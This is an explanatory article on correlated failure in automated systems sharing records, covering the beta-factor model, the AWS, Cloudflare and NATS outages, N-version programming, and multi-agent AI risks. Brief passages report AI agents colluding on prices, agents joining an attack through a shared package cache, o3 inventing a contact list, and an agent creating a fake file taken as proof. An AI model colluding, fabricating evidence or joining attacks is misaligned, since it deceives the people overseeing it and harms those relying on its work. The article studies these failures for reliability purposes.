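# Correlated failure among automated systems that share digital representations

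## What it means for automated systems to share a representation and fail together

Correlated failure occurs when several systems fail together more often than their separate failure rates would predict if they were independent. It matters more as automated systems increasingly read and change the same digital records, such as program code, address tables, flight plans, maps, and stock lists. Systems that each pass their own tests may still all fail at the same time. Reliability engineers study the subject as common-cause failure, computer scientists under multiversion software and concurrency control, and economists as systemic risk. Work on cascading failure covers power grids and other networks. More recently, researchers working on algorithmic monoculture have studied what happens when many decisions come from the same or very similar models.

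### What counts as a shared record

A shared record is a digital representation that two or more automated systems read or change and treat as the state of the world. For example, a program that consults a stock list acts on the number in the list without counting the boxes on the shelf. If the number is wrong, the action will be wrong too, however well the program works.

A code repository, which holds a program's source code, is a familiar shared record. Several agents (AI systems that take actions through tools over many steps) may edit it at once. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that looks up prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, which stores recent answers to avoid repeated look-ups, and changes the existing update function to clear a price from the cache when it changes that price. A second agent, which starts from the same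 code and cannot see the first agent's work, adds a function that changes many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change works alone, but with both in place, a price can fall from 100 to 80 in the database while the service still returns 100.

The Domain Name System, the internet's address table, is another kind of shared record. It matches names with the numerical addresses of machines, and at a large cloud company it changes too often for people to maintain by hand. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how Amazon's cloud division automates these updates for DynamoDB, a database service. One program draws up plans that assign machines to each name. Three copies of a second program, running independently in separate locations, write those plans into the table.

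The third case is invented, and simple enough to trace every kind of failure in it. A retailer keeps a count of the kettles in its warehouse. Ordering software uses the count to decide when to buy more, pricing software to set the price, and delivery software to quote delivery dates. The ordering and delivery software also update the count as kettles arrive and leave.

Agents can come to share representations even when nobody sets out to build a system of interacting agents. For *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted Australian and other industry representatives and found that companies rarely connect agents deliberately. Agents that work for different employees may still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

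In machine learning, "shared representation" usually means features inside a neural network that serve several tasks at once, rather than a shared record. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe such internal representations as numerical and "sub-symbolic", because no single value has a clearly defined meaning and the meaning may spread over many values. A stock count of 40, by contrast, has a plain meaning, and any program with access can read or overwrite it. Two neural networks with similar internal features may well make similar mistakes, but that similarity does not mean they share a record.

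### Independence and correlation

Two systems are independent if the failure of one leaves the probability of the other's failure unchanged. Suppose that systems A and B each fail once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion on which a system has to do its job. The probability that both fail on the same demand is

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

If the systems are independent, the second factor is still 1 in 1,000, and they fail together once in a million demands. If they always fail together, the second factor is 1, and joint failure occurs once in 1,000 demands, a thousand times as often, though neither system is less reliable. Weaker dependence also raises the joint rate. If B fails on one in ten of the demands on which A fails, the joint rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the rate for independent systems.

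A high joint failure rate can have different causes. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail from one shared cause, without any of them making another fail. In a cascade, one system's failure causes the next. The difference matters for repair because removing the original cause may not stop a cascade that is already under way.

The vocabulary comes largely from nuclear safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts common-cause failures among the significant contributors to the unavailability of safety systems, because they can defeat the spare equipment that plants install for protection. According to a *Technical Note* in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, the term "means different things to different people". In one framework for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the term covers only dependent failures whose causes are not explicitly included in the analyst's model of the plant,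 so an event stops being a common-cause failure once the analyst adds its cause to the model. This definition is useful for bookkeeping but is a poor guide to what physically happened.

### Five routes to joint failure

The retailer's three programs can fail together when they use *the same faulty input*. Suppose a warehouse worker enters 400 kettles when the shelf holds 40. The ordering software buys none, the pricing software cuts the price to clear a surplus, and the delivery software offers next-day dispatch of kettles the warehouse does not have.

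Automated systems can also misread correct data in the same way. For example, a shop's stock record might correctly show minus 5 because five customers have paid for kettles that have not yet arrived, but three programs written by separate teams treat negative numbers as zero. The ordering software then buys five too few, the pricing software sets a price without accounting for the waiting customers, and the delivery software promises the next five kettles to new buyers.

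*Conflicting writes* can produce a wrong count even when both programs calculate correctly. For example, the ordering and delivery software both read a count of 40. The delivery software subtracts 10 for a dispatch and writes 30. The ordering software, still working from 40, then adds 20 for new arrivals and writes 60, but the correct count is 50.

*Spreading errors* start in one program. For example, the ordering software misreads an invoice and records 500 kettles as due tomorrow. The pricing software halves the price because of that entry, hundreds of orders come in, and the delivery software gives customers dates that the warehouse cannot meet.

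The last route is *mutual reaction*, in which every entry is true and every program follows its rule. The pricing software cuts the price when stock is high, and the ordering software buys more when sales speed up. The price cut speeds up sales, which triggers a large order. The order fills the warehouse, and the full warehouse triggers another price cut.

What separates the routes is where the trouble starts and whether one system's action brings about another's failure. Each also has its own remedy.

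| Route | State of the record at the outset | Effect of one system on another | What would prevent the joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same faulty input | Wrong | None | A correct entry |
| Same blind spots | Right | None | Programs that err on different cases |
| Conflicting writes | Right | One overwrites or undermines another's change | Control over the order of reads and writes |
| Spreading errors | Right, until one system errs | One-way, along a chain | A check between one system and the next |
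| Mutual reaction | Right throughout | In both directions | Smaller or slower responses |

Failures caused by the same faulty input or the same blind spots are common-cause failures, while errors that spread from one system to another are cascades. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, instead sorts failures by the agents' goals. Agents that want the same thing may fail to coordinate, agents that want different things may come into conflict, and agents may also collude, which means cooperating when people do not want them to. That classification suits questions about incentives, but it is less useful to an engineer at the retailer, because the retailer's three programs all serve one owner and could fail by any of the five routes without a conflict of goals.

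### Cases that are hard to classify

Some joint failures are coincidences. A company that runs 50 independent systems, each of which fails on one day in 100, should expect two or more to fail on the same day about 33 times a year. Failure on the same day is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause, and it gets weaker as the number of systems grows.

A related mistake is to assume that a failure in a group of agents was caused by the group. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, warns against this inference, and Xia and colleagues found the problem in their own data. They had agents write 417 pairs of changes to Django, a widely used web framework, on tasks from the project's real history. At first they tested each change alone using only the tests for its own task, then tested the combined code using the tests for both tasks. A change that broke the other task by itself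 therefore seemed to cause a failure only when combined. Some agents had also edited the test files. Once Xia and colleagues discarded those edits and ran the same full set of tests every time, only one of 834 runs still showed a failure caused by the combination.

The mechanism is still real. The researchers constructed 36 tasks around real Django functions, with one change deliberately altering a function that the other relied on. The combined changes failed in 105 of 108 runs. Neither this figure nor the one for the historical tasks gives the everyday rate, because the constructed tasks were designed to make the failure likely and the historical ones come from work that developers had already reviewed and made compatible.

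A single faulty update can also start a cascade, so that one outage involves several routes to failure. This happened at Amazon on 19 and 20 October 2025. By AWS's account, one of the three programs that write to the address table ran unusually slowly while applying a plan. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main domain name in the region, another of the programs had written a much newer plan there. The slow program overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The faster program's clean-up routine then deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every IP address for that name.

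Up to that point, the failure was one of conflicting writes. It then became a common-cause failure, because every system that looked up the name got the same empty record and could not connect. One of these systems managed the physical machines behind EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers, and it gradually lost its registrations of those machines. Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but so many machines then needed registering again that attempts expired before they finished and went back into the queue. The backlog later delayed other systems, and EC2 did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m., more than eleven hours after the record was fixed. The labels "common-cause failure" and "cascade" describe individual steps of an outage better than the outage as a whole.

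Deliberate coordination is harder to distinguish from correlated failure, at least from outside. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) summarizes an Anthropic study in which pricing agents colluded, and in which agents that ran on the same model made correlated choices, so that one poor decision tended to recur across many of them. An observer who saw only the prices could see them move together in either case. Reid and colleagues list correlation without coordination as a risk in its own right, because many agents may reach the same decision at the same time from common signals, without communicating.

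Testing whether agents agree because they influence one another requires separating them. Blocking their messages may not be enough, because they can also communicate through the shared record. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes security incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI agents met in a shared package cache, a common store of software components, and most of those active there joined an attack. A cleaner experiment would give each agent a private copy of the record. If the agents still agree, that suggests they have common models or common inputs. Losing that agreement would show that they had been influencing one another, but not that they had a plan.

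### Why separate tests miss joint failures

The two systems described earlier each fail once in 1,000 demands. A laboratory that measures their failure rates separately will report 1 in 1,000 for each, whether they fail together once in a million demands or every time one of them fails. The two results therefore can't show how often both systems fail together, which is the figure that matters for the pair.

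Testers can find some shared blind spots by running both programs separately on identical cases and comparing which cases each gets wrong. This works only if the test includes the difficult cases, and the testers may have overlooked negative stock counts just as the programmers did. The tests also miss faulty input that both programs share, because they don't check the stock count itself, and a program that calculates correctly from a wrong count passes. Testing one program at a time can't reveal conflicting writes, which require a second writer, or spreading errors, which require both a faulty output and another system that accepts it. It can also miss mutual reaction between systems, which may take many rounds to build up.

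Recent reports on groups of agents reach much the same conclusion. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, advises testing for behaviour that emerges from interaction even when evaluators have found each agent safe, and testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), single-agent evaluations cannot predict collusion or cascading failures. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) adds that agents that avoid deceptive coalitions when tested alone might form them in certain communication networks.

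These are mostly arguments and recommendations, and they do not establish how often joint failures occur. Reid and colleagues (2026) describe a concrete case from AI Village, a public experiment. OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a fitting name in the shared file system, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list. A test of any one of them alone in a clean file system would not have included the file.

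Isolated tests can also understate a system's value. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that an imperfect AI system may still improve laboratory safety as a second check on people, provided that it does not miss the same hazards they do. A laboratory that tests the system alone could therefore reject a useful safeguard because of its low score, or install a high-scoring one that fails when its staff do.

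As a remedy, Reid and colleagues propose assembling the agents as they will run in practice, letting them interact over many rounds in a contained environment, and injecting faults such as corrupted outputs, delays and contradictory results. This requires a lot of testing because the number of possible states multiplies with each added agent, and testers have to repeat runs because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Testing in pairs would take less work, but Xia and colleagues point out that some failures may need three or more changes at once, even when every pair works.

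## Many systems reading the same faulty record

Engineers often protect an important system by installing a spare, such as a second sensor or server, or a second copy of a program that takes over when the first stops. A spare works well against faults that affect one unit at a time, but it helps much less when both units rely on the same power supply, design or record. Since the 1970s, reliability engineers have had a simple way to estimate how much such a common cause reduces a spare's benefit.

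### The beta-factor model

K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. The model splits each unit's failures into two parts. A fraction β (the Greek letter beta) has a common cause and strikes every unit at once. The remaining fraction, 1 − β, strikes each unit independently. If p is the probability that a unit fails on a given demand, then the probability that two units both fail is about

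P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]².

The term βp is the common cause, and the squared term is the chance that two separate faults coincide.

If p is 0.001 and β is 0.05, one failure in twenty has a common cause. The common-cause term is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, and the squared term is only about 0.0000009. The probability of joint failure is therefore roughly 0.00005, about 50 times the 0.000001 for fully independent units. The spare makes failure about 20 times rarer than with a single unit, whereas a fully independent spare would make it 1,000 times rarer.

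Adding a third identical unit barely reduces the chance of joint failure. Three independent units would all fail once in a billion demands, but in the model the probability stays at about 0.00005 per demand because the common cause disables the third unit too. To reduce joint failures, an engineer has to lower β or make each unit more reliable.

The model crudely assumes that a common cause always disables every unit, so it cannot represent a fault that disables only two of three. The value of β also does not indicate what the common cause is.

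Engineers who know of a common cause can include it explicitly in the calculation. Rausand and Lundteigen give the example of two pressure sensors that share a connection, which solids can plug. A shared record is like that connection. If the retailer's kettle count is wrong on one occasion in 2,000, and all three programs fail whenever it is wrong, the probability that they fail together is at least 0.0005. That is ten times the figure for the two units above, and better programming would not reduce it.

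### Where the values of β come from

Engineers estimate β from judgement, checklists or records of past failures. R. A. Humphreys published a checklist in 1987 with eight headings, including separation, training and tests. The engineer grades the plant under each heading, adds up the scores for those grades and divides by 50,000. The worst grades throughout give a β of 0.30 and the best give 0.001, but the scores themselves are based on expert judgement. The international safety standard IEC 61508 has a longer checklist of 37 questions, which gives values between 0.005 and 0.1 depending on the answers and the type of equipment. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, critics of that list complain that many questions are ambiguous, that nobody has explained the scores, and that fixing one or two weaknesses leaves β unchanged.

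Field data suggest that the usual values are too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and classified the failures as independent or dependent. They recommend values of 11% to 20%, up from the 5% to 7% in the industry's own data handbook. For shutdown valves the figure rose from 5% to 12%, which would more than double the joint failure rate in the example above. These values are averages, however. Some installations had no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment, and others had far more than their share.

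Shared faults are even harder to deal with in software than in hardware. Wyman and Johnson point out in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that shared hardware faults often appear at different times in different units, which has helped plants cope with them. Identical programs in identical systems, however, can fail at the same moment. Testing may not reveal the problem beforehand, because design defects can go undetected by the usual checks until unusual plant conditions trigger them, according to guidance from the US nuclear regulator (NRC, 2024).

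Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, tried to quantify this for a digital system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Because they had little failure data, they adapted Humphreys' checklist. They argue that physical separation alone does not protect software from shared failures, because two copies of a program in different rooms still contain the same defects. They therefore replaced the heading "separation" with one for the degree to which the copies receive the same input. Under their scores, identical software adds 0.24 to β, and a single source of input adds another 0.24. Two copies of one program that read the same record therefore have a β of at least about 0.48, even with the best grade for everything else.

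The reactor system has eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions, and each division has its own sensors. Shorthill and colleagues attribute 43% of each processor's software failures to causes that affect all eight processors, 57% to causes that affect the pair in one division, and 0.3% to causes that affect one processor alone. For hardware failures, 4.5% are attributed to causes that affect all eight and 12% to causes that affect a pair. These percentages come from a scoring table, not measurements, and the case study assumes that the processors have no software diversity. Still, the larger proportion of shared failures in software fits what happened in the UK in 2023.

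### The UK air traffic control failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK, could not process flight plans automatically for about six hours. NATS investigated the failure itself, and the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, appointed a panel that wrote the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

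Two copies of a program, a main one and a backup, read the same flight plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The program works out which part of each route lies in UK airspace and passes the details to controllers.

An airline's flight plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, converts the plan to a standard format and adds more waypoints before sending it to the countries concerned. On the morning of the failure, the main copy of the program correctly found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace. It then looked for the exit point, accepting only waypoints from the airline's original plan. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them. The next was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The airline's plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which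 the aircraft would pass hours before reaching Britain.

The program now had a route that left UK airspace before entering it. It disconnected itself, as designed, to keep apparently corrupt data away from controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, applied the same logic and disconnected itself too, less than 20 seconds after the sequence began.

NATS had put the two copies on separate hardware in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds. Those precautions would have dealt with a power cut or a broken machine, which is mainly what the backup was for, but they could not help here because both copies ran the same software and both feeds delivered the same plan. The backup failed after the main copy, but this was not a cascade, because the backup would have stopped on that plan even if it had read it first.

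The flight plan was valid. More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another, and NATS's design guide described how to handle duplicates, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, accidentally left that step out of the software. Both copies therefore had the same defect. Nobody had noticed it in five years and 15 million flight plans because the failure required at least six conditions to hold at once. The valid plan had the same effect as a faulty one because neither copy could process it.

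The plan was also hard to remove, because the messaging system that fed the program kept it at the front of the queue until the program confirmed processing it. Each restart therefore brought back the same plan and caused another shutdown. NATS's engineers worked through their usual steps for more than four hours before they called the manufacturer, whose staff estimated that they found a solution within about half an hour. They had the plan moved into a separate queue, and the rest then went through normally.

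Meanwhile, NATS staff entered flight data by hand, at about 60 plans an hour instead of the usual 700 to 800. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00 and to 30 by 13:00. Neither investigation found that the failure had endangered any aircraft. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the CAA panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

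Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025 much of that traffic stopped. Many otherwise unrelated companies depend on Cloudflare, and the monitoring firm ThousandEyes (2025) lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected.

The record in this case was a file listing features, the traits a machine-learning model uses to classify a request as coming from a person or a bot. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare copies it to every machine in its network, where traffic-routing software reads it. Unlike the AWS outage a month earlier, this outage did not involve conflicting writes.

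According to Cloudflare (2025), in an account published the same day, the trouble began at 11:05 UTC, when engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query retrieved the columns of a certain table without specifying a database. Before the change, it had access to only one. Afterwards it also had access to an underlying database with the same table, so it returned many of the columns twice, and the file more than doubled in size. The routing software had reserved memory for up to 200 features, well above the 60 or so that the file normally held. The new file exceeded that limit, the software crashed, and visitors to customers' sites began to see error pages at about 11:28.

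Cloudflare could have lost many of its machines that day without much harm, but all of them were reading the same faulty file. Adding more machines would not have helped, because they would have read that file too.

The network also had some diversity, because Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the routing software to a new one. Both versions failed. The new one crashed and returned errors, while the old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots would have blocked many real visitors. Different programs can therefore fail differently on the same faulty record, and a failure that produces no errors may take longer to notice.

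The outage was hard to diagnose because the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. The permissions change was reaching the database in stages, and only the parts that already had it produced a bad file, so every five minutes the network might receive a good file or a bad one. Engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, coincidentally went down at the same time. They eventually traced the problem to the file. At 14:24 they stopped new copies from going out, then installed an old one. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and the remaining services had recovered by 17:06.

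### AI models given the same wrong evidence

Language models often answer from material supplied by others, such as search results, a company's manuals or a file written by another agent, so several models may work from the same wrong document. The beta-factor model would lead us to expect them to fail together, but a language model can ignore a document or detect that it contradicts something else, which the flight plan software could not do.

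To measure the effect of sharing a faulty record, a test should compare models that all receive the same error with models that receive independent errors, keeping the amount of error the same in both groups. The second group is needed because wrong documents make models fail more often even when each model gets a different one, and models that fail more often also fail together more often. If the first group fails together more often than the second, the sharing is responsible.

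*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a small study for the publication Future Shock, made this comparison with a panel of nine older models and a panel of six current ones. It kept the questions, the amount of error and the scoring the same. The current panel showed no clear change in joint failure, but it answered only 100 questions, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The older panel showed a modest effect for wrong evidence, though Zinner does not consider the data good enough to confirm it.

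In a separate part of the study, severely conflicting instructions had a much larger effect, raising joint failure to 4.3 times its normal level, with an uncertainty range of 3.4 to 5.9. This was a deliberate stress test, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in practice, and it did not compare shared errors with independent ones. The effect may be larger because a model can recover more easily from a wrong fact in a document than from a serious conflict in its instructions, but the study did not test this.

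Academic researchers are more worried than this about shared documents, though mainly on the basis of argument. In an *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") survey of AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues count retrieval corpora, the collections of documents that AI systems search, among the dependencies that can expose otherwise independent organisations to a common failure. In their main example, an attacker tampers with a source that an electricity grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a switching action that is dangerous but looks routine, a tired operator accepts it, and other tools then reuse the same wrong information. The scenario is plausible, but the survey does not measure how likely it is.

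Other experiments show why the comparison with independent errors is necessary. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) is a benchmark of legal questions that does not test shared documents. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, against 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If those models made the same mistake after reading a misleading document, the document would not necessarily be the cause.

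### Limiting the damage

The input checks worked in both outages. The UK program detected an impossible route, and Cloudflare's software enforced its limit on features. The harm came from both programs then stopping altogether.

The CAA panel thought the program should have quarantined the bad plan and carried on instead of shutting down, and this seems right. NATS had told the panel that this was impractical, because the program could not determine whether it had one bad plan or many, and because the error interrupted the step that would have removed the plan from the queue. The manufacturer added that later messages often amend earlier ones, so losing a plan could corrupt the updates that followed. But staff already corrected a small number of rejected plans by hand, and one more would have taken them a few minutes. The program could also have been designed to shut down only after rejecting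 several plans in a row, which would have addressed much of NATS's worry about a wider fault.

Software can also go back to the last working version of a file like Cloudflare's, though the network would then miss the newest bots for a while. Cloudflare has said it will check its own files as strictly as it checks customers' files. Old data is more dangerous in air traffic control because aircraft change their speeds and routes all the time. NATS keeps four hours of flight data, but it had to restrict traffic after about two and a half hours.

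A check on format or size will also miss a wrong value that looks reasonable. A limit of 1,000 kettles would not have stopped the warehouse worker from entering 400 instead of 40.

*Staged release* means sending a new file to a few machines first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Cloudflare had good reason to send its file everywhere quickly, because attackers change their methods quickly. But the new software crashed as soon as it read the file, so even a one-minute trial on one machine in a hundred would probably have revealed the problem. The trial would have been less likely to reveal the fault in the old software, which kept running, unless someone was also watching the bot scores. Cloudflare's first list of fixes included a better way to switch off features across the network, but not a slower release.

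Staging makes less sense for a flight plan, which covers one flight and cannot wait for a trial. The nearest equivalent would have been to keep the backup from reading a plan that had just stopped the main copy. The manufacturer agreed with the panel that, with hindsight, the designers should have done this.

A second source of data protects against a wrong entry in the first, provided that the sources are separate. NATS had two data feeds, but they carried the same flight plan. Two stock systems that both copy the warehouse worker's entry would both show 400 kettles. When two separate sources differ, someone still has to find out which is wrong, and a third source costs more. The benefit may also be limited when the software is identical. In Shorthill and colleagues' scoring, the full group of eight processors differs from the pair in one division only in drawing on four sets of sensors,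 which lowers β from 0.57 to 0.43.

The little evidence available on language models favours changing the model over changing the source. Zinner had predicted that giving models different evidence would reduce joint failure more than replacing one model with another, but in two tests replacing the model reduced it more. The replacements differed from the originals in more than their maker, so the tests do not show which difference mattered. Choosing varied models also does not always help much. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of five models chosen for their diversity gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 under a majority vote, compared with 15.4 for comparison groups that answered as many questions. When at least four of the five had to agree, the difference almost disappeared.

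A backup running different software might have continued processing UK flight plans, if its programmers had included the missing step. NATS uses different programs for radar and for radio contact with aircraft, but told the panel that developing and testing them is expensive. EPRI, the US electric power industry's research institute, says that diversity also makes a system more complex and does little to protect against mistakes in the requirements, because every version has to follow the same ones.

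People can also serve as a backup. NATS calculated that about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, could replace 80% of the automatic capacity during the busiest seven months by entering plans by hand. The August outage cost as much as seven to nine years of their salaries. The panel still accepted NATS's view that the extra staff were not worth it, partly because so much manual typing would introduce new errors.

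## Independently built systems that fail on the same cases

Different software is a better backup than a second copy of the same software only if the two programs fail on different inputs. Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to achieve this through *N-version programming*, in which N teams independently write their own versions of a program from the same specification. Every version runs on each input, and a voting program accepts the majority's answer.

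If three versions each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, any given pair fails together once in a million demands. There are three pairs, so at least two versions fail together about three times in a million. With five versions, a majority would fail together about once in a hundred million demands.

Knight and Leveson report in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that supporters of the method expected it to reduce testing costs, because testers could compare two versions' outputs instead of working out the correct answers by hand. One suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. Airbus already used two different programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish railways used two around Gothenburg that turned the signals red whenever their outputs differed. But the expected savings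 depended on the versions failing independently, which earlier experiments had either assumed or not been designed to test.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. Nine were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and they emailed any questions about the specification. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version.

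Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. A version failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

Six of the programs never failed, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests, and even the worst was correct on 99%. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. Exactly two failed on 551 of these, three on 343, four on 242, and between five and eight on the remaining 119, including two tests on which eight failed.

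To work out how many joint failures to expect by chance, Knight and Leveson took each version's own failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given test is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

If the 27 versions fail independently, the probability that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of 27 terms, each multiplying one version's failure rate by the success rates of the other 26. The probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fail. At the measured failure rates, that is roughly 126 tests in a million, about a tenth of the number observed. The difference is 100.51 standard deviations, compared with the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

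The 27 programs contained 45 faults, and about half of the faults involved two or more programs. Some came from the same misunderstanding of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another fail 37 times, and the first version failed on all 37 of the cases where the second did.

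However, programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same tests. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers have limited precision. This made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more of them failed on the same test only eight times.

A shared education does not explain the joint failures, because each of the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in versions from both universities. Experience did not prevent them either, since the student with the most experience of this kind of programming, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem had been hardest.

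### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The main objection to Knight and Leveson's experiment was that the students had worked too casually, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Avizienis and his colleagues pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, which had six versions of a program, each in a different language. They had removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this was a count of faults rather than failures, and that the UCLA team had not tested for independence. Two quite different faults can make programs fail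 on the same input, while the cosine mistake, though shared, rarely made programs fail together.

Knight and Leveson also argued that their versions had more room to differ than UCLA's. Their specification was six pages long and left the algorithms open, while UCLA's was 64 pages long and prescribed many of them. A NASA-led team that included John Kelly, one of the critics, later produced 20 versions by a method close to the one UCLA favoured, and found that these did not fail independently either.

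Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected to the definition of failure. He argued that if most versions fail but give different wrong answers, the vote does not produce a wrong result, because no wrong answer has a majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed, since otherwise a program that aborted every time would count as perfectly reliable.

Which definition is right depends on what happens when the system stops. In Gothenburg a disagreement turned the signals red, which was safe. The UK flight plan software also stopped safely in 2023, but at great cost to passengers and airlines. In this experiment the definition made no difference, because voting on each of the 241 outputs separately, as the critics had suggested, gave identical results.

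Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument about independence, because they had measured it and their critics had not. The critics were probably right that careful development reduces joint failures. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment by Cai and colleagues in which better training, a stable specification and cleaner procedures drastically reduced joint failures. That is compatible with the 1986 result, which Knight and Leveson claimed only for the problem they studied.

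### Why isolated teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically how programs written in complete isolation can fail together. They consider all the programs that people might write for a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the probability that a program chosen at random from these fails on x. Later writers call θ the *difficulty function*.

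*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a flight control program, for which landing in turbulent wind shear is probably harder than level flight in calm air. For the retailer's software, a stock count of minus 5 may have a high θ, while a count of 40 has a θ close to zero.

Take one input x and two versions, each chosen at random without regard to the other. Each fails on x with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Now average over all inputs, giving more weight to those that occur more often. A single version fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty, and both versions fail with probability E[θ²], the average of the squared difficulty. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

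P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent, and the variance is the excess over that rate. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. So if some inputs are harder than others, two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their programmers worked separately.

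Suppose θ, the probability that a version fails on a given input, is 0.1 for 1% of inputs and 0 for the rest. One version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. If their failures were independent, they would fail together with probability 0.001² = 0.000001, which is 100 times lower. When one version fails, the input must be among the difficult 1%, so the other version has a 1 in 10 chance of failing too, compared with 1 in 1,000 across all inputs. In the beta-factor model this pair would have a β of about 0.1, although no single event disables both programs.

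Versions that rarely fail can still fail together more often than independent versions would, if their failures are concentrated on certain inputs. If θ were 0.001 on every input, each version would be just as reliable as in the example, but the rate at which two versions fail together would be 0.000001.

The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that might have been written. A particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs, and so never fail together, which is better than independent failures would achieve. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing a coin twice and getting two heads, which does not show that the coin is biased.

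The same reasoning shows how much a vote can help. On an input with difficulty θ, a majority of three versions fails with probability

3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³.

For θ = 0.1 this is 0.028. In the example, 1% of inputs are that difficult, so the vote fails with probability 0.00028, which makes it 3.6 times as reliable as a single version. An engineer who assumed independence would have expected it to be more than 300 times as reliable.

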